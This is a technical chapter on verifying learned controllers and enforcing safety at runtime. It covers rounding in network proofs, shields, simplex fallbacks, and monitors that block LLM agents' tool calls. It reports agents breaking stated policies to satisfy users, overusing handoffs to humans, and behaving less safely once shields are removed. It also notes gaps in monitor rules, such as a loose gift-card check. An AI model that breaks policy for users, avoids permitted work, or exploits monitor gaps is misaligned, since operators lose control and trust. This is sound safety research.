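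The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample refutes any other tool's claim of a proof. If the output misses those conditions by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against the other tools. Ladner and colleagues concede that very close cases remain undecided, because the reference run also rounds its numbers.

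### When the proof no longer fits the network

In an extreme case, rounding can invalidate a proof. Suppose a network computes a braking request of −5, adds $10^{20}$ in one layer and subtracts it in the next. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can prove that the output is −5, but rounding makes the actual output 0, as in the earlier rounding example, and the car coasts. Trained networks are unlikely to contain such weights, but a supplier could insert them deliberately.

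Ordinary rounding errors are small enough for a safety margin to absorb. In the car's envelope at 10 m/s, an error of 0.0001 m/s² changes the required gap by about 0.1 mm. But at the edge of the invariant, only full braking is permitted, so an output of −4.9999 m/s² already breaks the contract. One remedy is to prove the envelope for brakes slightly weaker than the real ones, for instance 4.99 m/s² instead of 5. The proof then tolerates errors of up to 0.01 m/s² in a full-braking request. A network that picks one of several advisories needs a different kind of margin, because a tiny error can change which advisory has the highest score. The verifier has to show that the best permitted advisory's score leads by more than the largest possible error.

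A new processor or compiler can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. The proof still covers the network if its margin is larger than any rounding error. But converting the weights to a number format with fewer bits produces a different network, which needs its own proof.

After retraining, the proof about the envelope still holds, but the proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. In VerSAILLE, the engineer only has to repeat the network check, which took about two minutes for the retrained car-following network with the default approximation. Repeating the check may be too slow if it takes five hours or if the network keeps learning while it drives. An installer can at least compare a checksum of the weights with the one recorded at verification, to avoid running a network that the proof doesn't cover.

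The proof also covers only the inputs in the verified region, and the network receives measurements instead of the true state. If the sensor can overstate the gap by 0.5 m, a network that accelerates fully at a measured gap of 17.35 m may do so at a true gap of 16.85 m, which is too small. The verifier can include this error by treating the measured gap as a separate variable within 0.5 m of the true one. For a camera, this would require a formula describing all images that show an obstacle 17 m away, in any weather and light.

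### Why these methods do not reach language models

α,β-CROWN can propagate bounds through transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so the architecture itself is not the main obstacle. One problem is size. A collision-avoidance network with 270 units has about 11,000 weights, and a language model with 8 billion is some 700,000 times larger. Teuber and colleagues note that verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, but only for *local robustness*, which means that the output stays the same for small changes around one given input. A proof about a control loop needs a statement about every input that the loop may produce.

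When the component is a language model, even describing those inputs is hard. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Adding a single "not" to a prompt may reverse the reply it calls for, and prompts with no word in common may mean the same thing. Most points in a box around the numbers that represent one prompt correspond to no text, and the box leaves out most paraphrases of that prompt.

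The specification is also missing. VerSAILLE needs a formula that determines for each state and action whether the action is permitted. We can write one for "the command contains no path outside this directory", but a harness can check that on each reply without any proof about the model. Nobody has a general formula over tokens for "the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else", so a faster verifier would not make that property provable.

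The earlier results for language-model loops, such as Qin and colleagues' deterministic server and the type-checked tool calls of *Language-Based Agent Control*, make no assumption about the quality of the model's answers. If a proof about such an agent requires its actions to stay within certain bounds, a program outside the model has to check each action before it takes effect.

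## Runtime shielding and fallback controllers

A *shield* is a program that checks each action a learned component proposes and lets only safe ones reach the plant. It doesn't depend on the component's weights, so the same shield works for a small network, a large one or a human operator.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield. A *preemptive* shield acts before the learned component and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield acts after the component and replaces its proposed action only if that action is unsafe. A preemptive shield is enough if the component always picks from the list. If the component may ignore the list or return nothing, the loop also needs a check afterwards.

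### Computing a shield in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within these limits, a learning algorithm tries to save energy. The shield is the result of five steps:

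1. An engineer writes the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "in the next step". A tool translates them into a *specification automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state as soon as the run violates a requirement.
2. A second machine, the *abstract plant model*, describes what the plant may do. It must allow everything that the real plant can do, and it may allow more. It contains no probabilities or energy costs.
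3. The two machines together define a *safety game*. In each round, the environment chooses an observation and the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. An algorithm computes the *winning region* $W$, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing for ever.
5. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game in $W$ whatever the plant does next.

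With $F(s, a)$ for the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$, the permitted set is

$$P(s) = \{a \in A : F(s, a) \subseteq W\}.$$

To find $W$, the algorithm starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that meet the requirement now, and repeatedly removes states from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state:

$$W_{i+1} = \{s \in W_i : F(s, a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some } a\}.$$

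It stops when a round removes nothing.

The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres might flow in and none flow out. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres may drain during three seconds with the valve closed.

One round of removal isn't enough for the car approaching an obstacle. At 10 m/s, the first round removes gaps below 4.375 m, where the car would collide within one cycle even under full braking. The second round removes states that lead only to states already removed, which raises the limit to 7.5 m. The third raises it to 9.375 m and the fourth to 10 m, where it stays. This final limit is the stopping distance $v^2/(2b)$ from the earlier invariant. The real car has infinitely many states, so a tool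 needs either a finite abstraction or a formula like this one.

### The theorem and its premises

A loop with a post-posed shield never violates its specification if four premises hold:

- The plant model covers reality. Whenever the loop applies $a$ in state $s$, the real next state is in $F(s, a)$.
- The start state is in $W$.
- Every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action.
- In every cycle, the shield delivers a permitted action in time.

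The proof is the same induction over cycles as for the car's contracts, with $W$ as the invariant. It requires no assumptions about the learned component, so it holds even if the component's outputs are random, adversarial or missing.

An algorithm that computes $W$ from a game removes every state without a permitted action, so every state left in $W$ has one. An envelope written by hand may lack this property, as the car with no permitted action at 11 m showed, so someone has to prove it separately. The premise about time needs its own argument in either case, because the players in a game take turns and choose instantly.

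The game's rules assume that the plant follows its model, so the controller wins if the plant does something the model excludes. Without this rule, the environment could win by flooding the tank at an arbitrary rate, and no shield would exist. In the tank's game, every such violation leads to a single "paradise state", where the shield permits every action for the rest of the run. So if a burst pipe drains the tank faster than the model allows, the guarantee lapses, and the shield also stops blocking the action that would empty the tank.

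Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, relative to the model, the shield never blocks an action needlessly. For every action it blocks, there is some plant, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. A coarser model allows more plant behaviour, so its shield blocks more actions.

### Experiments with shielded learning

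Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with and without shields on five tasks:

| Task | Safety requirement | Time to compute the shield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Only unshielded robots received negative rewards |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | As above |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Don't hit walls | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
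| The Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | Not reported | No violations with the shield, and an unchanged score |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 s | Both agents found an optimal policy, the shielded one sooner |

The shields were quick to compute because each needed only a small part of the state. The car's shield reads which side of the car has a wall within 60 pixels. In Seaquest, the network receives only the screen image, but the shield reads the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator. A real vehicle would have to measure such quantities, and the theorem would then depend on the accuracy of its sensors.

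Engineers can't safely remove the shield after training. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe one. Penalising unsafe proposals helps but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one. This happened even when agents received a negative reward for each blocked action.

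### Switching to a verified fallback controller

Computing a winning region requires a search over all possible actions, but the simplex architecture needs only one verified fallback controller and a set of states from which that controller keeps the plant safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call this set the *recoverable region*, $S_r$. It must contain no unsafe state, and the plant must stay in $S_r$ forever if the fallback takes over anywhere in $S_r$.

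In each cycle, the switching logic computes every state the plant could be in at the end of the cycle if the loop applied the advanced controller's action. If all of these states lie in $S_r$, the loop applies that action. Otherwise, it applies the fallback controller's action. Checking only the end of the cycle is enough here because the state includes a specification automaton that never leaves its error state, so a violation during the cycle can still be detected at the end.

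A recoverable region is never larger than the winning region, and a weak fallback makes it smaller. If the car's fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the switching logic intervenes at gaps where harder braking would still have been safe.

Verification tools also tend to underestimate $S_r$, because they compute with sets slightly larger than the true ones. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore enlarge $S_r$ while the system runs. When the advanced controller's action would lead outside $S_r$, their tool draws a box around the new states and follows the fallback from there for a limited number of cycles. If every path returns to $S_r$ or enters a safe set that it never leaves, the tool adds the states to $S_r$. Otherwise, it searches for a *patch*, a short sequence of actions that leads from the new states back into $S_r$, and adds it to the fallback.

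In a small example, a variable $x$ has to stay between −3 and 8, and $S_r$ initially runs from −1 to 2. A new proof extends $S_r$ to 4. Starting from 6, the fallback would let $x$ rise past 8, but a patch of two "down" commands makes 6 safe, and a second patch extends $S_r$ to 8. Extending $S_r$ by a new proof or by a patch provably preserves the two conditions on it.

The main test used a simulated racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car had to stay on the track and leave the kerb within 2 time units of touching it. Computing an initial region took about 20 minutes, and each check of whether to switch took about 10 ms. Each proof that extended the region took less than a second. The first lap needed many such proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each.

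Over 7.5 laps, the smallest boxes led to 2,945 extensions and 123 fallback interventions. Boxes four times as wide led to 803 extensions, but the fallback intervened 268 times because more of the proofs failed. Repairing the fallback was much slower and took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend repairing it in a simulator before deployment.

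The simulated car can change its speed instantly, so stopping is a safe fallback almost anywhere on the track. A real racing car needs room to brake and would have a smaller recoverable region. Proving things while driving also makes the verification tool part of the software that everyone has to trust, because an error in it could add an unsafe state to $S_r$.

### The default action for a missing output

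The switching algorithm of Maderbacher and colleagues has no branch for a missing output. In each cycle, it calls the advanced controller, then the fallback, and then compares the results. If the advanced controller hangs, the algorithm never calls the fallback.

Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the agent proposes at least one action, but their shield is easy to extend. The agent may submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield applies the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action itself. We can extend this to a missing output by treating it as an empty list. The loop then needs a timer to end the wait and a *default action* to apply.

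Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m. Full acceleration needs 17.35 m, so the shield permits it for one cycle. Afterwards the car is doing 11 m/s with 14.75 m left, and it needs 12.1 m to stop. If the next output is missing, the result depends on the default:

| Default action | Gap after the cycle | Speed | Stopping distance | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
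| Full braking | 9.88 m | 8.5 m/s | 7.23 m | Yes, with 2.65 m to spare |
| No acceleration | 9.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | No |
| Repeat the last action | 9 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | No |

If the actuators hold their last command, the car repeats its last action. The shield had approved that command for only one cycle from a particular state. After the repetition, the car hits the obstacle at more than 7 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

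An output may be missing in any cycle, and any number of outputs may be missing in a row. The default action $d(s)$ must therefore satisfy

$$F(s, d(s)) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } s \in W.$$

The default must be an action the shield permits in every state the loop can reach. For the car, only full braking meets this condition, because the shield permits nothing else at the edge of $W$.

No fixed default action works for the water tank, which may overflow if the valve always stays open or run dry if it always stays closed. Closing the valve one second after opening it would break the three-second rule, whatever the water level. The default must therefore depend on both the level and the time since the last switch, so the program that supplies it needs its own sensor readings and memory. That program must also keep working when the learned component fails, but one crash can stop both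 a network and its shield if they share a processor.

The default action must also arrive in time. The learned component can work one cycle ahead, proposing the next action while the car carries out the current one. When the cycle ends, the shield tests the proposal against the newly measured state and brakes if the proposal is missing or fails. Because the proposal was computed from an earlier state, it may be a poor choice, but the shield still rejects it if it is unsafe. The test also takes time, although for the car it is a single formula.

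### Making a shielded system do its job

A shield that replaces every proposed action with full braking satisfies the safety theorem, but the car never reaches its destination. Even a shield that intervenes as little as possible can't get the car there if the learned component never proposes moving forward when it is safe to do so.

Adding a deadline to a goal turns it into a safety requirement that a shield can enforce. In another of Maderbacher and colleagues' tests, two connected tanks feed a drain. Whenever the level in the right tank falls below 0.12 m, it must reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. One advanced controller never adds water, so the fallback takes over at the last moment it can still meet the deadline, refills the tank and returns control.

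If a robot must repeatedly return to its charger but has no deadline, there is no last moment at which a shield must send it back, so a shield that intervenes only when necessary would never intervene. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) solves this with counters. Its shields enforce *ω-regular* specifications, a large class of requirements about infinite runs that includes recurring goals.

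The first step is to analyse a graph of the plant's states and actions to find which actions the system must never take, which it may take only finitely often, and which groups of actions lead towards the goal. If a run keeps visiting states where such a group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

At run time, the component outputs a probability for each action. The shield sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero. For each group, it counts the visits since the system last took one of the group's actions, and adds $\gamma$ times this count to the probabilities of the actions in that group. It subtracts a similar amount from the probabilities of actions that may occur only finitely often. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, drops any action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

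Suppose that at a junction, a robot carries on working with probability 0.9 and takes the corridor to the charger with probability 0.1. After $c$ visits without taking the corridor, the probability of taking it, before the threshold applies, is

$$\frac{0.1 + \gamma c}{1 + \gamma c}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, this reaches 55% after ten visits. With $\theta = 0.05$, the other option disappears after 170 visits, so the robot always takes the corridor from then on. With $\gamma = 1$, this happens after 17 visits. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the robot is running, for example when its battery is low.

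The guarantee requires a complete graph of the plant, but not its probabilities or rewards, and a start state from which the system can achieve the goal. The learned component must also give every action some probability. If it gave all the probability to a forbidden action, the shield would have none left to rescale. The same problem occurs if the component produces no output. Equal probabilities for all actions should work as a default, since the shield removes the forbidden actions and the counters provide the rest of the guarantee.

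The guarantee also depends on how the plant behaves. Suppose the charger is behind a door that sometimes jams. If the proof treats the plant's behaviour as demonic, the door may jam at every attempt, so no shield can guarantee that the robot gets through. Anand and colleagues also have a version that treats the outcome as random, in which case the robot gets through with probability 1. Treating the outcome as random is similar to the fairness assumption that was hard to justify for a learned component, but it concerns the door. It is reasonable if each attempt has a fixed chance of success, and false if the door is locked.

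Anand and colleagues tested their shield on 383 random grids, in which a robot trained only to collect rewards also had to keep visiting a given region. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often over 100,000 steps than a robot whose choices were only made more random. Raising $\gamma$ led to more visits and lower rewards, especially when the region was far from the rewards. They also used the shield to make a simulated lunar lander touch down on its pad rather than just anywhere safe, but they provide recordings of this instead of success rates.

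### Shields that limit risk and compute as they go

If every action carries some risk, the winning region may be empty. A *probabilistic shield* instead uses a probabilistic model of the plant. For each action, it calculates the risk of a violation within the next $h$ steps, assuming the safest choices afterwards, and blocks the actions that are too risky.

With a fixed limit, such a shield might block everything. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits action $a$ if

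$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \text{lowest risk available}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. It therefore always permits at least one action, but it sets no absolute limit on risk. If the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 80%. Small risks also add up. If each decision has an independent 1% risk of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in 100 decisions is 63%.

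A shield with too short a horizon can miss a danger. Suppose the car's shield checks only two cycles ahead. At 10 m/s with a gap of 10 m, it permits coasting, because braking in the second cycle leaves the car 0.625 m from the obstacle. But the car is then still moving at 7.5 m/s, too fast to stop in time. In the winning-region calculation, the limit at 10 m/s stopped rising only after the fourth round.

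Computing a probabilistic shield before deployment means analysing every action in every state, and the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier study of a comparable game in which this took about six hours for a horizon of 10. Their *online* shield analyses only the next decision, while the agent is on its way to it. In two-player Snake on a laptop, with 200 computations per setting, the times were:

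| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 20 steps | Under 1 s | About 3 s |
| Nearly 30 steps | Over 10 s | Minutes |

With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost a game because of a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an unshielded agent.

These figures are measurements, and Könighofer and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the method has no upper limit on computing time. They recommend it only where the agent can wait or do something else until the analysis is finished. A service robot can wait at a junction, but a car moving at 10 m/s can't, so it would need a timer and a default action verified in advance.

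### When the plant model is wrong

Fulton and Platzer address the assumption that the plant model covers the real system's behavior. Their system has a *controller monitor*, which is the ModelPlex test for permitted actions that VerSAILLE also uses, and a *model monitor*, which checks whether the last observed step (the old state, the action and the new state) fits the model's equations. As long as it fits, the learning algorithm may choose only verified actions. If it doesn't, the algorithm may choose any action.

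The argument for lifting a proof's restrictions after the model has failed is that they no longer have any basis, and the action that would help may be one the model rules out. The safety theorem covers only plants that behave as modelled, so it doesn't apply to actions taken after a failure. The theorem also allows for a state with no verified action, but only because the modelled process ends there, whereas a real car would keep going.

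Their tests used a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states:

| Plant | Learning method | Crashed | Lost the car in front | Followed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
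| Random jumps in the gap | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jumps in the gap | Without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors eliminated crashes in the modelled plant and nearly eliminated them when the distance between the cars had a 5% chance of shrinking by 2 units. But in both cases, the car fell too far behind from about 96% of the starting states, so the controller was safe but mostly useless. A variant rewarded the learner for returning to states that the model describes. With a 50% chance of such jumps, it crashed from 34 states instead of 41, which is too small a difference to conclude much.

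Fulton and Platzer's model monitor for their simplest car requires the new speed to equal the predicted speed exactly. With a noisy sensor, this test would fail in almost every cycle, so the rule would permit unverified actions nearly all the time. A model for a real car has to predict ranges instead of exact values.

A monitor also detects a wrong model only after the plant has deviated from it. Suppose the running example's car is doing 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m when it reaches ice, where full braking achieves 3 m/s² instead of 5. After one cycle, the monitor measures a speed of 8.5 m/s where the model predicted 7.5 m/s. The car now has 7.4 m left and needs 12 m to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision. For a car like this, the earlier contract that requires full braking outside the invariant seems better than letting the component choose freely.

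Engineers can get an earlier warning by building a margin into the model. They might prove the car safe for any braking rate between 4 and 5 m/s², and have the monitor raise an alarm when full braking achieves less than 4.5 m/s². If the brakes wear gradually, the alarm comes while the proof still applies. With this margin, a car travelling at 10 m/s has to keep 12.5 m of clear road instead of 10 m. A sudden patch of ice can still cut the braking rate from 5 to 3 m/s² within one cycle.

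## Runtime enforcement for language-model agents

When the learned component is a language model that calls software tools, an action is structured text that names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. The plant consists of databases, mail servers and other companies' services. Nobody has a complete model $F(s, a)$ of it, so an engineer can't compute a winning region like the water tank's. Designers instead write rules about the *trace*, which is the list of calls so far with their arguments and results.

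If a rule only restricts which calls may follow which, the agent can't break it by making no call, so unlike the car, it has a safe default action in every state, which is to refuse. Refusal isn't always safe when a rule requires a later call, such as "after writing a file, read it back", because an agent that stops before making that call breaks the rule.

### One rule as a formula and as a monitor

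Take the rule "no refund before the agent has confirmed the customer's identity". In temporal logic, with $\Box$ for "at every step" and $\blacklozenge$ for "at some earlier step", a first attempt is

$$\Box\,(\text{refund} \to \blacklozenge\,\text{confirmed}).$$

This is too weak. Once one customer has confirmed her identity, it permits refunds on anybody's order. The formula has to connect the two calls through their data. If $\tau[t]$ is the call at position $t$ of the trace, and *identify* is a tool that returns a customer record, the rule becomes

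$$\forall t\;\forall o\;\big(\tau[t] = \text{refund}(o) \;\to\; \exists t' < t:\; \tau[t'] = \text{identify, with result owner}(o)\big).$$

A monitor for this rule needs to store only the set $K$ of customers identified so far in the session. $K$ starts empty, and when *identify* returns a customer, the monitor adds that customer to $K$. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor looks up the order's owner and blocks the call unless the owner is in $K$.

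| Proposed call | $K$ before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund Ana's order | Empty | Block |
| Identify the customer (the tool returns Ana) | Empty | Allow, then add Ana to $K$ |
| Refund Ana's order | Ana | Allow |
| Refund Ben's order | Ana | Block |

The weaker formula would have allowed the last call.

The monitor enforces the rule whatever text the model outputs, as long as every refund passes through it and the order's owner doesn't change between the check and the refund. "Identified" means only that a tool returned a record. If the tool accepts an email address as proof, anyone who knows the address counts as identified.

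### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which builds the check into text generation:

1. A grammar restricts the model's output to well-formed tool calls. The model generates the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards its tokens and the model generates it again.
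2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads any stored data that the rules mention, such as the order's owner.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into a logical formula. A solver then determines whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules.
4. If one could, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the whole call and the model tries again.

Step 1 needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial providers don't expose, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new reply after each rejected one. Both methods work with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and neither led to any violations with it. Constrained generation completed 42.1% of a set of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for repeated requests, and used 40% fewer output tokens.

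The main theorem is that if the trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the trace still complies after that call. A second theorem is that every run that ends normally complies. A trace complies if some continuation would satisfy the rules, so a rule that requires a later call blocks nothing until the model tries to finish. If the call is still missing then, the run ends in an error state, which the second theorem doesn't cover.

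Both proofs are ordinary written arguments. They assume that the solver, the parser and the functions that read stored data work correctly, and that no other process changes that data. Agent-C accepts a call only after the solver returns a positive answer, so a timeout cannot cause it to accept a forbidden call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 tasks in which the user wants something that the policy forbids. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 added retail tasks and did what the user wanted in 5, even though the policy was in its prompt. With Agent-C, it broke no rules. The checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

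### Checking a plan before the first call

A monitor of past calls can let an agent start a job that the rules won't allow it to finish. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to prevent this by having the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of stages joined by tool calls, each with a condition for taking it. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks three properties:

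- Every call meets the precondition of its tool.
- The plan can't get stuck, because at every stage before the end at least one condition is true.
- Every path through the plan satisfies all the rules.

The car's controller at 11 m lacked the second property. To check the third property, Soteria adds variables to the plan that exist only for the proof. They record the order of the calls, their arguments and results, and which results each value came from. In one example, a plan looks up a flight reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The plan omits that check, so Dafny rejects it before the agent cancels anything.

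The planner receives the error message and may try again up to eight times. It can also reuse previously verified sub-plans for standard procedures. With GPT-5.4-mini, reusing sub-plans produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote each plan from scratch.

If no attempt succeeds, the agent starts work with the best partly verified plan. Even a fully verified plan is only advice in the default mode: the harness shows the model the remaining steps, but the model may call other tools. A runtime monitor, similar to the one for refunds, therefore checks every call. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of runs broke no rule when the agent had an unverified plan. Verification and sub-plans raised this to 80%, and only the monitor raised it to 100%. (A stricter mode permits only the calls in a verified plan.)

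He et al. list the conditions under which the plan check is sound. The main one is that each tool behaves as its contract describes. The monitor checks every result against the contract and aborts the run if a result violates it, but by then the tool has already acted.

Their tests used 164 tasks from a newer version of τ-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and other tools. The table shows both teams' results. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

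| System and model | Tasks | Runs without a violation, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini | Airline | 64.0% → 100% | 34.0% → 60.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
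| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which gives an agent without enforcement no credit for tasks it finishes by breaking a rule. If those tasks are counted too, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without Soteria and 18.6% with it.

Planning can also raise the price of a task. Making a new plan after each customer message raised the price of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. But on Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the price fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

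### What 100% conformance means

A monitor that blocks every violation of a list of rules should score 100% on a test that counts violations of those same rules. A lower score would mean the monitor has a bug. The 100% score therefore doesn't show that the rules capture the policy, and some of the published rules don't match it.

Kamath and colleagues' retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but their printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Their printed identity rule is too strict because it accepts only a lookup by email, while the policy also allows a name and postcode. Writing the rules took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark. They corrected some encoding errors and added missing rules while auditing their results, so the test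 tasks influenced the rules.

Both teams also tested AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that blocks calls by fixed rules. On airline tasks, 65% to 79% of its runs were free of violations in Kamath and colleagues' tests, and 62% to 86% were in He and colleagues'. AgentSpec is as deterministic as the two teams' own systems, but a monitor can't enforce a rule that its language can't express or that its user has translated badly. Both teams translated the rules for AgentSpec themselves while having a competing system.

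He et al. discuss Agent-C but did not run it, so these results don't show whether Soteria or Agent-C is better. Soteria's lead over AgentSpec in completed tasks is also less certain than it appears in the table. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% on average and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

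### An authorization core with machine-checked proofs

A monitor is a program and may have bugs. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, so the proofs apply to the same functions that decide on each call.

In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Before the mail tool runs, the core checks that

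- the data carry the label "public",
- the text came from a designated tool that removes private fields,
- the address equals the one returned by a designated directory lookup, and
- both the user's list of permissions and the application's have a send left.

If all this holds, the core deducts one send from each list before it lets the tool run. A failed send still counts, because the message may have gone out before the error.

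The theorem on authority states that both lists cover every call the core admits, that no permission exceeds its quota, and that each address obtained at run time came from the designated lookup. Lean proofs verify selected parts of this claim for the deployed code, as well as the check on where the text came from. The proofs assume, without verifying, that the Python code that translates the policy and invokes the tools is correct, and so are the declarations of what each tool does, the directory's answers and the judgement of any human reviewer. They also assume that calls happen one at a time.

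Much of the work concerns changes to a policy, where intuition is unreliable. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each. Its policy lists one deletion of B, then one deletion of A, and the monitor uses up the first entry that matches each action. Now someone widens the first entry to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, this uses up the widened entry, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A again, which the original policy forbade.

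Agenra therefore tries to prove that the new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 policy changes they wrote, which they note are not a representative sample. The checks certified all 21 changes that preserve the old sequences and none of the 30 that don't, and a typical check took about a tenth of a second. A certified policy may still be unsafe. For example, if the limit on sends rises from one to two, every old sequence is still allowed, but Alice may get the report twice.

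### When no proposed call conforms

| System | After a blocked call | If the problem persists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | The model generates another call, up to a fixed number of tries | The harness records an error message, adds it to the prompt and queries the model again |
| Soteria | The model receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan | The model has to find its own way; the tests stopped every run after 100 steps |
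| Agenra | The permissions stay as they were, and the agent may propose another call; some rules make a call wait until a requirement is met | The application has to change the policy or grant new permissions |

None of these systems guarantees that the agent will find a conforming call. Agent-C's published transition rules do not limit how often the error message can recur, so the loop needs a separate limit on attempts. Agenra can stall even when the agent makes no mistakes. If the mail server fails during the only permitted send, the attempt still uses up the quota, and the report stays undelivered until somebody permits another send. Counting failed attempts is reasonable for messages and payments, where a duplicate may be worse than a delay.

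Handing the case to a person is often the best option. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a user demanded a refund to the wrong account, and the agent using Agent-C refused and referred the case to a human. Agents can overuse this option, though. Without enforcement, Opus 4.6 made the required database change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a person. With Soteria's plans, it attempted the change every time. The plans seem to have helped this model mostly by providing the next step, which a monitor that only blocks calls can't do.

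### Workflows verified under an assumption about each step

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies the workflow around the model rather than blocking individual calls. A workflow is a graph of steps, such as "find the bug", "write a fix" and "test the fix". A language model annotates each step with preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In one faulty workflow, the testing step refers to evidence from the repair step, but each step starts with an empty conversation and nothing passes the evidence on.

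The proof depends on an assumption called *LLMExec*. If $\Pi$ is the information available before a step, the assumption is

$$\Pi \models \text{precondition} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \text{LLM}(\text{step}, \Pi):\; \Pi' \models \text{postcondition}.$$

The quantifier makes this an angelic claim, which requires only that success be possible, so even a step that succeeds once in a thousand attempts satisfies it. The proof therefore shows that a verified workflow has no gaps in its design, but not that a run will succeed.

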